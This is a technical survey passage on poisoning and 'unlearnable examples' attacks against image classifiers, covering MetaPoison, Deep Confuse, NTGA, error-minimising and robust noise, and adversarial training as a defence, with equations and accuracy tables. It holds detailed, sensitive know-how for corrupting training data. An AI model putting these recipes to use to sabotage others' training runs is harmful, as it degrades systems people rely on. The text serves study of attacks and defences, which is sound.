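Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoid storing the training run by retracing it from the final parameters, adding back each step that gradient descent subtracted. Memory use therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps, although computing time still does. An exact reversal would need the gradient at the earlier parameters, which the attacker has not yet recovered, so the algorithm uses the gradient at the later ones, which is close when the steps are small. Muñoz-González and colleagues also cut training short, at 200 steps for a network with ten hidden neurons and at between 60 and 100 for linear models.

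Like the attack on support vector machines, this one starts from copied points with wrong labels, so it is not clean-label. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, it raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, and the small network's error to 25%. On MNIST, with 1,000 training images, it almost doubled the error of logistic regression when less than 6% of the training data was poisoned.

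The attack did much less to a deep network. Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisoned images to 1,000 pictures of the digits 1, 5 and 6 and trained a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. Its error rose slightly, but not significantly, while the error of logistic regression under the same conditions rose from 2% to 4.3%. Poison made against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network. They concluded that deep networks might be more resilient, at least when less than 1% of the training data is poisoned. They reported no running times.

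### Two steps and many models: MetaPoison

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found that poison optimised against one surrogate fits that surrogate's current weights and fails to steer newly initialised networks. They therefore unrolled only two training steps at a time, but started from many different sets of surrogate weights.

MetaPoison uses 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. For every update of the poison, the attacker copies each surrogate, trains the copy for two steps on data that include the poison, and measures the attacker's loss. The attacker then averages the 24 losses, differentiates the average with respect to the poisoned images and adjusts the images. Each surrogate then trains normally for one more pass through the data. A surrogate that reaches the end of its schedule restarts from new random weights. Over 60 updates, the attacker therefore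 optimizes the poison against networks at many stages of training and from many starting points.

Huang, Geiping and colleagues defend unrolling only a few steps with earlier results showing that, under mild conditions, the approximation error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, while rounding errors grow with each step. They add that an exact gradient for one particular run would overfit to that run. The first argument is weaker than it sounds for deep networks, because the error can shrink very slowly along flat directions. The second is stronger, because an exact derivative through a training run that differs from the victim's is of little use.

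Huang, Geiping and colleagues built MetaPoison for targeted attacks, and their attacker also chooses which wrong label the test image should receive. The poisoned images keep their correct labels. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 and may also shift the colours slightly. Against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training set succeeded in 40% to 90% of attempts, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. The surrogates were usually six-layer convolutional networks. Poison made with a ResNet-20 also worked more than 70% of the time on two other architectures. Making 500 poisoned images took about six GPU-hours.

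MetaPoison's main experiments all concern single targets, so these success rates do not measure an availability attack. The attack was designed to leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, and it did except when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data. Huang, Geiping and colleagues report in an appendix that the method also works for indiscriminate poisoning. MetaPoison matters for availability attacks mainly because it showed that poisons made by simulating two training steps can affect a full training run, provided the attacker averages over enough networks.

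### Deep Confuse: training a noise generator

*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) aims directly to lower clean test accuracy. Its method, Deep Confuse, trains a second network, the noise generator g with parameters ξ, to take an image and output its perturbation, instead of optimising a separate perturbation for every image. The generator is similar to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and expands it again, but it outputs noise instead of a reconstruction. Its last layer computes ε·tanh(·), which keeps the noise between −ε and ε and so within the perturbation budget.

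The attacker looks for the ξ that maximises the loss on clean images of a classifier trained on x + g(x). Updating the generator and the classifier in turn, as in a generative adversarial network, did not converge. Feng and colleagues decoupled the two, running 500 rounds with these steps:

1. Start a new classifier from random weights and hold the generator fixed.
2. Train the classifier on perturbed images. Before each step i, record its parameters θᵢ and the current batch of clean images and labels.
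3. When the classifier has finished training, return to the first record. Use the current generator to perturb the recorded batch, and compute the parameters θ′ that one training step from θᵢ would produce.
4. Measure the loss of θ′ on the clean version of the same batch, and change ξ to increase it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every record in order, then begin a new round.

The temporary parameters θ′ serve only to update the generator, and the recorded run stays as it was. In symbols, with learning rate α for the classifier and β for the generator, steps 3 and 4 are

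$$\theta'=\theta_i-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+g_\xi(x_i);\theta_i),y_i),\qquad \xi\leftarrow\xi+\beta\,\nabla_\xi\mathcal{L}(f(x_i;\theta'),y_i).$$

This is unrolling with k = 1. For a small α, the clean loss after the step is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta')\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta_i)-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{perturbed}}(\theta_i).$$

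The generator has to make the gradient on perturbed images point away from the gradient on clean ones, so that a training step that lowers the perturbed loss raises the clean loss. Each update accounts for only the next training step, but the updates cover a whole training run, and the classifier has already trained on perturbed images before the later updates.

Recording every θᵢ takes as much memory as plain unrolling. Feng and colleagues avoid this by keeping two copies of the generator. At each training step, they use the classifier's current parameters to update one copy, then train the classifier on noise from the other copy, which stays fixed. At the end of the round, they replace the fixed copy with the updated one. Changes to the generator therefore do not affect the classifier until the next round, so the parameters θᵢ are the same as before and arrive in the same order. The method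 computes the same updates without storing the run.

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.032 (about 8/255) and a network with five convolutional layers, clean test accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On MNIST it fell from 99.32% to 0.25%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the poisoned network's errors on MNIST are systematic. But MNIST's ε of 0.3 allows each pixel to change by up to 30% of its range, and accuracy dropped sharply only above 0.15. A third test used two ImageNet classes, bulbul (a songbird) and jellyfish, with ε = 0.1. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but there were only 100 test images and the standard deviation between runs was 11 points.

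Feng and colleagues then showed the CIFAR-10 classifier only the noise that the generator produced for test images, and it gave the correct label 72.98% of the time. The generator had therefore encoded the class in the noise, and the classifier had learned to decode it. The generator had not been trained on the test images, so a data owner could presumably perturb new photographs by running them through it once.

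In Feng and colleagues' tests, the noise also transferred to VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on CIFAR-10, and to random forests and a support vector machine on MNIST. They gave no running time, but Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, reported that Deep Confuse needed five to seven days to perturb CIFAR-10. The attack's strength also depends heavily on the surrogate. When Yuan and Wu used a surrogate with two convolutional layers, the poisoned accuracy on the same architecture was 44.84% on CIFAR-10 and 46.21% on MNIST, much higher than in the original experiments.

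### Replacing the training run with a formula

Yuan and Wu avoid simulated training altogether. Their attack, known as NTGA, relies on a theoretical result about very wide neural networks. In such a network, each parameter barely moves during training, so a straight-line approximation around the random starting parameters θ₀ remains accurate:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0).$$

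The approximation is linear in θ, which makes training with squared error as tractable as linear regression. How much a training step on one image changes the prediction for another depends on the neural tangent kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0),$$

a measure of how similar the two images are from the network's point of view. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel depends on the architecture but not on the random start. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) summarises the theory: when such a network trains by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, it provably becomes a kernel machine, and its kernel stays constant throughout.

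Let D be the training set, V the attacker's validation set and Y the matrix of training labels. K_DD holds the kernel values between pairs of training images, and K_VD those between validation and training images. Averaged over random starts, the network's predictions on V after training for time t are

$$\bar f_V(t)=K_{VD}\,K_{DD}^{-1}\left(I-e^{-\eta K_{DD}t}\right)Y.$$

At t = 0 the predictions are zero. As t grows, the exponential term approaches zero and the formula approaches ordinary kernel regression. At time t, the network has learned a share 1 − e^(−ηλt) of any pattern in the labels that corresponds to an eigenvalue λ of K_DD, so it learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

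The perturbations enter only through the two kernel matrices. The attacker substitutes the formula into the outer objective and obtains a single maximisation:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(K_{VD}(\delta)\,K_{DD}(\delta)^{-1}(I-e^{-\eta K_{DD}(\delta)t})\,Y,\;Y_V\big).$$

Yuan and Wu solve it with ten gradient steps, cutting back any perturbation that exceeds ε. Because K_DD has an entry for every pair of training images, the attacker can coordinate perturbations across images.

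The attacker has to choose a training time t, and the best attack for one t can be poor for another. Suppose a one-weight linear model trains on the single point (1, 1), and the attacker can move its input to 0.5. The prediction for a test input of 1 is then 2(1 − e^(−0.25ηt)), compared with 1 − e^(−ηt) on clean data. At ηt = 10, the attack raises the prediction from 1.00 to 1.84. At ηt = 1, the same attack lowers the prediction from 0.63 to 0.44, because the smaller input also slows training. With a convolutional surrogate, a ResNet-18 trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images reached 33.29% test accuracy when the attacker set t to 8, but 81.45% when the attacker assumed infinite training. Small values of t worked better against convolutional networks, and larger ones worked better against fully connected networks.

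### The cost of assuming infinite width

A constant kernel means the simulated network never learns new features. Loo, Hasani and colleagues, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, describe the kernel as frozen in the infinite-width limit, whereas an ordinary network's kernel changes during training. NTGA cannot account for how perturbations will affect that change. Yuan and Wu found that the formula closely matched the training of a finite fully connected network, and they attribute the remaining gap to the network's limited width. However, that network classified only about half of CIFAR-10 correctly even on clean data, so it is a limited proxy for the networks trainers use.

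The formula also assumes squared error and full gradient descent. Yuan and Wu trained ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 with cross-entropy, small random batches and image augmentation, and the attack still worked on both. They suggest that wide surrogates help the attack transfer because their loss changes more smoothly as the data change, and they measured lower peak curvature in wider networks.

With the kernel, the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of training steps, but K_DD has an entry for every pair of images. For 40,000 images that is 1.6 billion entries, or 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of images. Yuan and Wu therefore divide the training set into blocks and solve each one separately, which ignores interactions between blocks. With a fully connected surrogate on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 kept 89.78% accuracy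 when each image was its own block, 49.61% with blocks of 1,000 and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. Processing the whole dataset in blocks of 4,000 took about five hours on one graphics card. Pooling layers, which most modern image networks have, make the kernel so slow to compute that Yuan and Wu left them out of the surrogate.

The table gives clean test accuracy for the two attacks that perturb every training image. Each NTGA row uses the best of the six training times t that Yuan and Wu tried. This somewhat favors the attacker, who would have to choose t without seeing the trainer's results.

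| Attack and dataset | ε | Surrogate | Trainer's network | Clean test accuracy, before and after | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Confuse, MNIST | 0.3 | CNN, 2 convolutional layers | Same | 99.32% → 0.25% | Not reported |
| Deep Confuse, CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | CNN, 5 convolutional layers | Same | 77.28% → 28.77% | 5–7 days (Yuan and Wu's rerun) |
| Deep Confuse, two ImageNet classes | 0.1 | CNN, 5 convolutional layers | Same | 88.5% → 54.2% | Not reported |
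| NTGA, MNIST | 0.3 | Infinitely wide CNN | Finite CNN | 99.49% → 15.64% | Not reported |
| NTGA, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Infinitely wide CNN | ResNet-18 | 91.92% → 33.29% | About 5 hours |
| NTGA, two ImageNet classes | 0.1 | Infinitely wide fully connected network | DenseNet-121 | 98.40% → 72.80% | Not reported |

In Yuan and Wu's own comparison on CIFAR-10, which reran Deep Confuse on a finite version of the same convolutional surrogate, NTGA lowered accuracy more than Deep Confuse did on both ResNet-18 (33.29% against 41.10%) and DenseNet-121 (37.79% against 54.99%). In some cases, a single large gradient step did nearly as well as ten. Against a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy was 39.97% with one step and 40.52% with ten, which suggests attackers could cut the running time considerably.

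### Later comparisons and the return of exact gradients

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by eight methods. Accuracy was 55.32% with NTGA and 40.21% with Deep Confuse, which reverses Yuan and Wu's ranking. Error-minimising noise, which never optimises the outer objective, lowered accuracy to 30.76%. They warn that such results depend heavily on the dataset and the architecture, and cite two earlier studies that disagree about whether error-maximising noise beats NTGA. Still, their test gives an attacker little reason to prefer a slow simulation for a fully perturbed dataset. They also cite a measurement in which NTGA took 5.2 hours and error-maximising noise about half an hour under the same settings.

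Neither simulation-based attack accounts for adversarial training. When Hapuarachchi and Xiong adversarially trained a VGG-19 with changes of up to 4/255, it reached 83.41% accuracy with NTGA's images and 84.91% with Deep Confuse's, compared with about 85% with clean ones. An attacker could in principle simulate adversarial training, but each simulated step would then need its own optimisation. In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues list the amount of computation required as an open problem for unlearnable data in general.

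Recent work has returned to the explicit two-level problem in settings where the attacker controls little of the data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that combines backward differentiation with an efficient data structure to compute exact gradients through thousands of training steps, even for models with billions of parameters. An attack using these gradients on the accuracy-lowering poisoning problem that Lu and colleagues studied for deep networks reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack reduced it only to 91%.

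That is a smaller drop than NTGA or Deep Confuse achieves, but the problem is harder because most of the training set stays clean. Lu and colleagues also set no perturbation budget, so their result is little evidence of what an attacker could do within 8/255. Their method relies on the training outcome changing smoothly with small changes in the data. An attacker can design the simulated run to meet this condition, but the trainer decides how the real run works.

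## Error-minimising noise and its extension to adversarial training

An attacker can avoid simulating a full training run by leaving the test loss out of the objective. Huang and colleagues perturb the training images so that a model's training loss on them falls close to zero almost at once. Training uses the gradient of the loss to update the weights, and for cross-entropy this gradient shrinks with the loss. The gradient with respect to the correct label's score has a size of 0.9 when the model gives that label a probability of 10%, but only 0.01 when the probability is 99%. An image with a loss near zero therefore hardly changes the weights, as if the model had already learned it.

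The attacker looks for surrogate weights θ and perturbations δ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i).$$

Huang and colleagues describe this as a bi-level problem, but both levels minimise the same quantity, so it is a single minimisation over θ and δ together. The attacker's outer problem is missing, as the formula contains no test loss and no unperturbed image. Some solutions of this minimisation do not help the attacker. Making no change was optimal in the earlier one-weight example, and it is also optimal for any network large enough to fit the clean training set perfectly. The objective does not require harm, so the harm must come from how the algorithm reaches a low loss.

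### The algorithm

For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the attacker repeats these steps:

1. Update the surrogate's weights M = 10 times, each time on a batch of images with their current noise added.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take T = 20 projected gradient steps on the noise of every training image. Each step moves every pixel by ε/10 in the direction that lowers the loss, then cuts back any change larger than ε.
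3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed training set, and stop once it is below λ = 1%.

In symbols, one step on the noise is

$$\delta_i\leftarrow\text{clip}\Big(\delta_i-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{10}\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\Big).$$

Twenty such steps can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Huang and colleagues use more weight updates per round on harder datasets, 20 for CIFAR-100 and 100 for a subset of ImageNet. For class-wise noise, each image contributes one step to the pattern its class shares, and the attacker stops at an error rate of 10%.

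Ten weight updates are few, since one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 391. Huang and colleagues state that the noise works only if the attacker limits these updates, but they don't explain why in detail. The likely reason is that a fully trained surrogate would already classify the images by their content. Its loss would be low without any noise, and further steps on the noise would mostly strengthen features already in the clean images. After ten updates the surrogate has learned little about the content, so the noise has to supply most of the information that lowers the loss. The surrogate learns the noise patterns in its next ten updates, and the next round of noise reinforces them.

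Generating sample-wise noise for CIFAR-10 takes about 60% of the time of an ordinary training run, and generating class-wise noise takes about 10%. Fu and colleagues reran the method in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, and training the surrogate took 0.4 hours.

### Sample-wise and class-wise noise

The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after Huang and colleagues perturbed every training image by up to 8/255. They made all the noise with a ResNet-18, so the other three rows show how well it transfers to architectures the attacker did not use.

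| Trainer's network | Sample-wise noise, before and after | Class-wise noise, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.42% → 18.89% | 94.37% → 13.45% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.04% → 20.25% | 95.12% → 14.71% |
| VGG-11 | 91.27% → 29.00% | 91.57% → 16.93% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The noise transfers to other architectures almost without loss, though VGG-11 keeps some accuracy under sample-wise noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 14.81% with sample-wise noise and 3.95% with class-wise noise.

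With class-wise noise, a network can lower its training loss by recognising ten patterns and ignoring everything else. For sample-wise noise, Huang and colleagues argue that the noise has no explicit link to the label, and that the network ignores images whose loss is already low. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) makes this explanation doubtful. It reports that a linear classifier could fit 99.99% of CIFAR-10 training images carrying sample-wise noise, compared with 46.53% of clean ones. Perturbations within each class must therefore have much in common, even though they are optimised separately, which fits the view that the network learns the noise as a shortcut.

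Class-wise noise also withstands image augmentation better than sample-wise noise. When the trainer used Mixup, which blends random pairs of images and their labels, accuracy recovered to 58.51% under sample-wise noise but only to 17.63% under class-wise noise. With a routine that varies contrast, brightness, sharpness and rotation, accuracy reached 42.70% under sample-wise noise and 22.89% under class-wise noise.

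An attacker can vary class-wise noise slightly by generating two patterns per class and picking one at random for each image. ResNet-18 then reached 25.41% accuracy. Huang and colleagues present this as a simulation of several users who each apply their own noise. The noise can also cover only part of the image. A 16 × 16-pixel patch, placed at random in a 32 × 32 image, held accuracy to 19.19%, although an 8 × 8 patch left it at 87.23%.

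### Noise made with less of the data

All these results come from perturbing the whole training set, but some of Huang and colleagues' other experiments more closely match the weaker attacker in their threat model.

In one experiment, they made class-wise noise on ImageNet and applied it to CIFAR-10. They shrank the ImageNet pictures to 32 × 32 pixels and matched each CIFAR-10 class to an ImageNet class that looked similar, such as ox for deer and zebra for horse. Three networks trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images reached around 10% accuracy. This attacker could make the noise without seeing the trainer's images, but still had to add it to every one of them.

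The face-recognition experiment relaxes that requirement too. Huang and colleagues perturbed the photographs of 50 people in WebFace, a collection of 10,575 identities, using 100 other people's faces to generate the noise. A model trained on the partly perturbed collection recognised clean photographs of the 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. The protection was much weaker against face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The model learned to compare faces in general from the remaining 10,525 identities, so it could compare those of the 50 as well.

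In both experiments the attacker perturbed every image of the classes it wanted to protect. A small share of clean images from the same classes is enough to undo the effect. When 80% of CIFAR-10 was perturbed and the rest was clean, ResNet-18 reached 86.85% accuracy.

### Why adversarial training weakens the noise

Let ε_adv be the trainer's defence budget, the largest change the trainer makes to each pixel during adversarial training. The trainer then solves

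$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i^{a}\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i+\delta_i^{a};\theta),y_i),$$

where δᵢ is the attacker's noise, now fixed, and δᵢᵃ is the trainer's own perturbation, which the trainer recomputes at every step. The noise fails because the trainer can still find images with a high loss close to the protected ones. Fu and colleagues plotted the training loss on protected CIFAR-10 images and found that, as ε_adv grew, the curve rose until it coincided with the curve for clean images.

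Adversarial training with a small budget removes most of the effect of error-minimising noise. With noise of 8/255, Fu and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 13.20% accuracy after ordinary training, 71.43% after adversarial training with an ε_adv of 2/255, and 88.62% with 4/255. Adversarial training at 4/255 on clean images gave 89.51%, so the noise had lost nearly all its effect. On CIFAR-100, 1/255 was sufficient. In Huang and colleagues' earlier tests, a trainer with a budget of 8/255 reached 85%, and tripling the noise to 24/255, which makes it far more visible, lowered this only to 79%.

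Adversarial training, the defence, also lowers accuracy on clean data. In Fu and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.66% to 89.51% at 4/255 and to 84.79% at 8/255. An attacker who only causes a trainer to adopt this defence therefore still lowers the model's accuracy by several points.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that the defence works against any noise within a known budget. Take a clean image x and its poisoned version x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If ε_adv is at least ε, the trainer's perturbation can be −δ, which restores the clean image. The worst loss the trainer can find is therefore at least the loss on the clean image:

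$$\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta^{a}\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta+\delta^{a};\theta),y).$$

Averaged over the data, the left-hand side is the ordinary loss on clean data and the right-hand side is the loss that adversarial training minimises. The inequality holds for every model and every attack of size ε, even one designed to counter the defence.

The bound leaves an attacker two openings. First, it helps the trainer only if the right-hand side becomes small, and adversarial training often leaves it fairly large. Second, if ε_adv is smaller than ε, the perturbation −δ may be larger than ε_adv allows, and the inequality can fail. Tao and colleagues add that an ε_adv much larger than ε makes the bound loose, so the trainer would ideally know the attacker's budget.

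They also study an artificial two-class problem that can be solved by hand. Each example has one strong feature, with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the example's class, and many weak features with means of +η or −η. An attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse or triple the mean of every weak feature. Suppose η is 0.01, there are 10,000 weak features, and each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The best classifier for clean data is then 92% accurate on clean data, compared with 50% for the best classifier for the reversed data and 90% for the best classifier for the tripled data.

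Adversarial training with a budget of 2η raises these two figures to 84% and 92%. In the reversed case the trained classifier ignores the weak features, and in the tripled case it reduces their weight to about the right level. Tripling makes the training data easier to classify, much as error-minimising noise does, but here it lowers accuracy by only two points. Error-minimising noise does far more damage on real images, probably because it can add patterns that clean images do not contain.

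### Robust Error-Minimising noise

Fu and colleagues try to lower the loss that an adversarial trainer will see. Their Robust Error-Minimising noise adds the trainer's perturbation to the attacker's objective, making it a min-min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{\|\delta_i^{a}\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i+\delta_i^{a};\theta),y_i).$$

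The attacker chooses noise for which even the highest-loss image nearby has a low loss. The attacker's guess at the trainer's budget, ε_adv, must be smaller than ε. Otherwise the inner maximisation can again cancel the noise with −δ, and no noise can bring the loss below the loss on the clean image. Fu and colleagues found that setting ε_adv to half of ε gave the most consistent protection.

Noise from this formula still failed against an adversarial trainer who randomly cropped and flipped the images, as most trainers do. Fu and colleagues therefore average over random transformations t of the same kind, so that the attacker minimises

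$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\ \max_{\|\delta_i^{a}\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathcal{L}(f(t(x_i+\delta_i)+\delta_i^{a};\theta),y_i)$$

for each image. The averaging proved essential. With noise of 8/255, an attacker's guess of 4/255 and a trainer who really used 4/255, ResNet-18 scored 48.16% with averaging and 89.41% without it. Against ordinary training, which included the same crops and flips, the noise without averaging worked perfectly well (18.55%, compared with 27.09% with averaging). Only the combination of transformations and adversarial training defeated it.

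The nested loops make the method slow. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, the attacker takes ten steps on the noise. Each step uses five random transformations, and each transformation requires ten gradient computations to find the trainer's perturbation and one more to differentiate the loss with respect to the noise. The attacker holds the trainer's perturbation fixed for that last computation, because the maximum has no formula to differentiate. The noise steps take 550 gradient computations and an adversarial weight update adds 11, for a total of 561. Plain error-minimising noise takes 11 in the same setup, so the robust version should take about 51 times as long. Fu and colleagues measured 22.6 hours against 0.4, a factor of 56.

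A wrong guess about the trainer's perturbation radius can hurt the attacker, mainly when the guess is too low. When the attacker prepared for 2/255 and the trainer used 4/255, accuracy rose to 75.14%, compared with 48.16% for a correct guess. When the attacker prepared for 4/255 and the trainer used 2/255, accuracy was 30.69%, only about five points higher than with a correct guess. The attacker is therefore better off overestimating the radius than underestimating it, within the limit that ε sets.

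The noise's effect also depends on the trainer's architecture. Noise made with a ResNet-18 limited an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to 40.65% accuracy and a VGG-16 to 65.23%, but a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48%, close to the 83.27% it achieved on clean images.

### A simpler way to make robust noise

The min-min-max attacker perturbs images adversarially both when updating the surrogate's weights and when updating the noise. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, removed each perturbation in turn and tested the resulting noise against adversarial training with a radius of 4/255. With both in place, accuracy was 46.72% and generating the noise took 22 hours. With only the adversarial noise updates, accuracy rose to 88.28%, so the protection was gone. With only the adversarial weight updates, accuracy fell to 37.90% and the time to 6 hours. The innermost maximisation,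 used in the noise updates, therefore took most of the computation and made the noise less effective.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the noise overfits to a narrow range of worst-case perturbations. Their Stable Error-Minimising noise uses random perturbations of the same maximum size instead when updating the noise, but still updates the surrogate adversarially. This lowered accuracy further, to 30.26%, and still took 6 hours.

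The extension to adversarial training starts from the attacker's full objective against an adversarial trainer, with the test loss as the outer problem. In practice, the procedure lowers the training loss over both weights and noise, so the test loss is again left out. The remaining improvement is a closer imitation of the trainer.

In *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Fang, Li and colleagues propose a similar procedure, which they call min-max-min. The attacker first finds noise that minimises the surrogate's ordinary loss, without adversarial perturbation, and then trains the surrogate adversarially on the result. Fang and colleagues justify this by arguing that the surrogate in the min-min-max method is not robust. This claim is hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' algorithm, which updates the surrogate on adversarially perturbed images, or with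 Liu and colleagues' finding that the method works because of those updates.

A more distinctive part of their method is a penalty on the surrogate's predictions for clean images. With K classes and a predicted probability pₖ for class k, the attacker adds

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(p_k-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

to the loss for each image when updating the surrogate. The penalty is zero when the surrogate spreads its prediction evenly over all classes. For ten classes it cannot exceed 0.09, which is small next to a typical cross-entropy loss. It brings clean images back into the objective, though not as the original outer problem did. There the attacker could influence clean performance only through the poisoned data, whereas here the attacker trains the surrogate directly to be uninformative about clean images. The real trainer will do no such thing. The penalty may still help, because a surrogate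 that cannot use the content of an image has to rely on the noise.

The table compares the clean test accuracy (%) of these methods on CIFAR-10 with a noise budget of 8/255. Both attacker and trainer use ResNet-18. "Built for" is the attacker's guess at the trainer's budget, and for Stable Error-Minimising noise it is the size of the random perturbations.

| Training images | Ordinary training | ε_adv = 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
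|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66 | 93.74 | 92.37 | 90.90 | 89.51 |
| Error-minimising | 13.20 | 22.08 | 71.43 | 87.71 | 88.62 |
| Robust Error-Minimising, built for 2/255 | 20.60 | 22.60 | 25.41 | 46.18 | 75.14 |
| Robust Error-Minimising, built for 4/255 | 27.09 | 28.21 | 30.69 | 35.80 | 48.16 |
| Stable Error-Minimising, built for 4/255 | 10.52 | 12.16 | 21.68 | 23.43 | 31.92 |
| Min-max-min, built for 4/255 | 12.71 | 14.71 | 15.38 | 15.51 | 23.12 |

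The last two rows come from separate papers, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Some of Liu and colleagues' other results are erratic. Against a trainer using 4/255, noise built for 2/255 gave 35.63% and noise built for 3/255 gave 62.09%, even though 3/255 is closer to the trainer's value. Differences of a few points between methods probably mean little.

On CIFAR-100 the gains are smaller. At 4/255, Fang and colleagues report test accuracy of 23.00% for their method and 27.35% for Robust Error-Minimising noise. It is still hard to prevent DenseNet-121 from learning. On CIFAR-10 with their noise, it reached 72.42% when the attacker's surrogate was a ResNet-18 and 58.66% when the surrogate was also a DenseNet-121.

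### How large the poison budget must be

Every attacker in the table has at least twice the trainer's budget. Fu and colleagues also tested noise of 16/255, but only against trainer budgets of up to 8/255. These experiments therefore do not contradict the theorem of Tao and colleagues, which applies when the trainer's budget is at least as large as the attacker's.

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) describes an attack on the model's robustness to perturbed test images rather than its accuracy on clean ones, so it does not directly challenge the theorem. The attacker adds small perturbations that reinforce weak features, and the conventional defence budget of ε is not enough to counter them. The paper recommends a budget of at most 2ε. This makes sense geometrically because a test image perturbed by ε can lie up to 2ε from the poisoned version of the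 same image, so a trainer has to search that far to cover it.

Zhu and colleagues ask when an attacker's noise can make the set of all images within ε_adv of a poisoned one linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can sort them all correctly. When the noise does this, adversarial training cannot remove the easy pattern. They prove that if noise of size g makes the training set linearly separable, some noise of size g + ε_adv makes the enlarged set separable too.

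To see why, suppose a linear classifier with weights w separates poisoned images from two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The trainer's perturbation can lower an image's margin by at most ε_adv times the sum of the absolute weights. If the attacker moves every pixel by a further ε_adv in the direction that favours the correct label, the margin rises by that maximum amount.

On this account, the gap between the two budgets is what matters, and Fu and colleagues' results for plain error-minimising noise are consistent with this. Noise of 8/255 against a trainer using 4/255 left accuracy at 88.62%, about a point below the corresponding clean result. Doubling both budgets kept their ratio the same but widened the gap from 4/255 to 8/255, and accuracy fell to 64.71%, 20 points below the corresponding clean result. Zhu and colleagues found that error-minimising noise of 4/255 makes 99.87% of CIFAR-10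 linearly separable and noise of 2/255 makes 93.15% separable, which suggests that the gap needs to be a few steps of 1/255 wide.

A second theorem gives a ratio: noise of at most four times ε_adv is enough, provided that

$$e^{-d\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2NC},$$

where d is the number of pixel values, N the number of images and C the number of classes. Zhu and colleagues use this result to explain why a trainer with a budget of 2/255 fails against noise of 8/255. But CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values per image, 50,000 training images and ten classes, and for these numbers the condition holds only if ε_adv is at least about 48/255. The theorem doesn't cover the experiment, even though the outcome matches its conclusion.

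The outcome also depends on details that neither theorem includes. Zhu and colleagues trained without augmentation and found accuracy below 30% for defence budgets up to 2/255. Fu and colleagues cropped and flipped the images and measured 71.43% accuracy at a defence budget of 2/255, with error-minimising noise of the same size. An attack can work without linearly separable noise. A linear classifier fits only 78.49% of CIFAR-10 images with Robust Error-Minimising noise of 8/255, yet this noise resists adversarial training better than linearly separable noise does.

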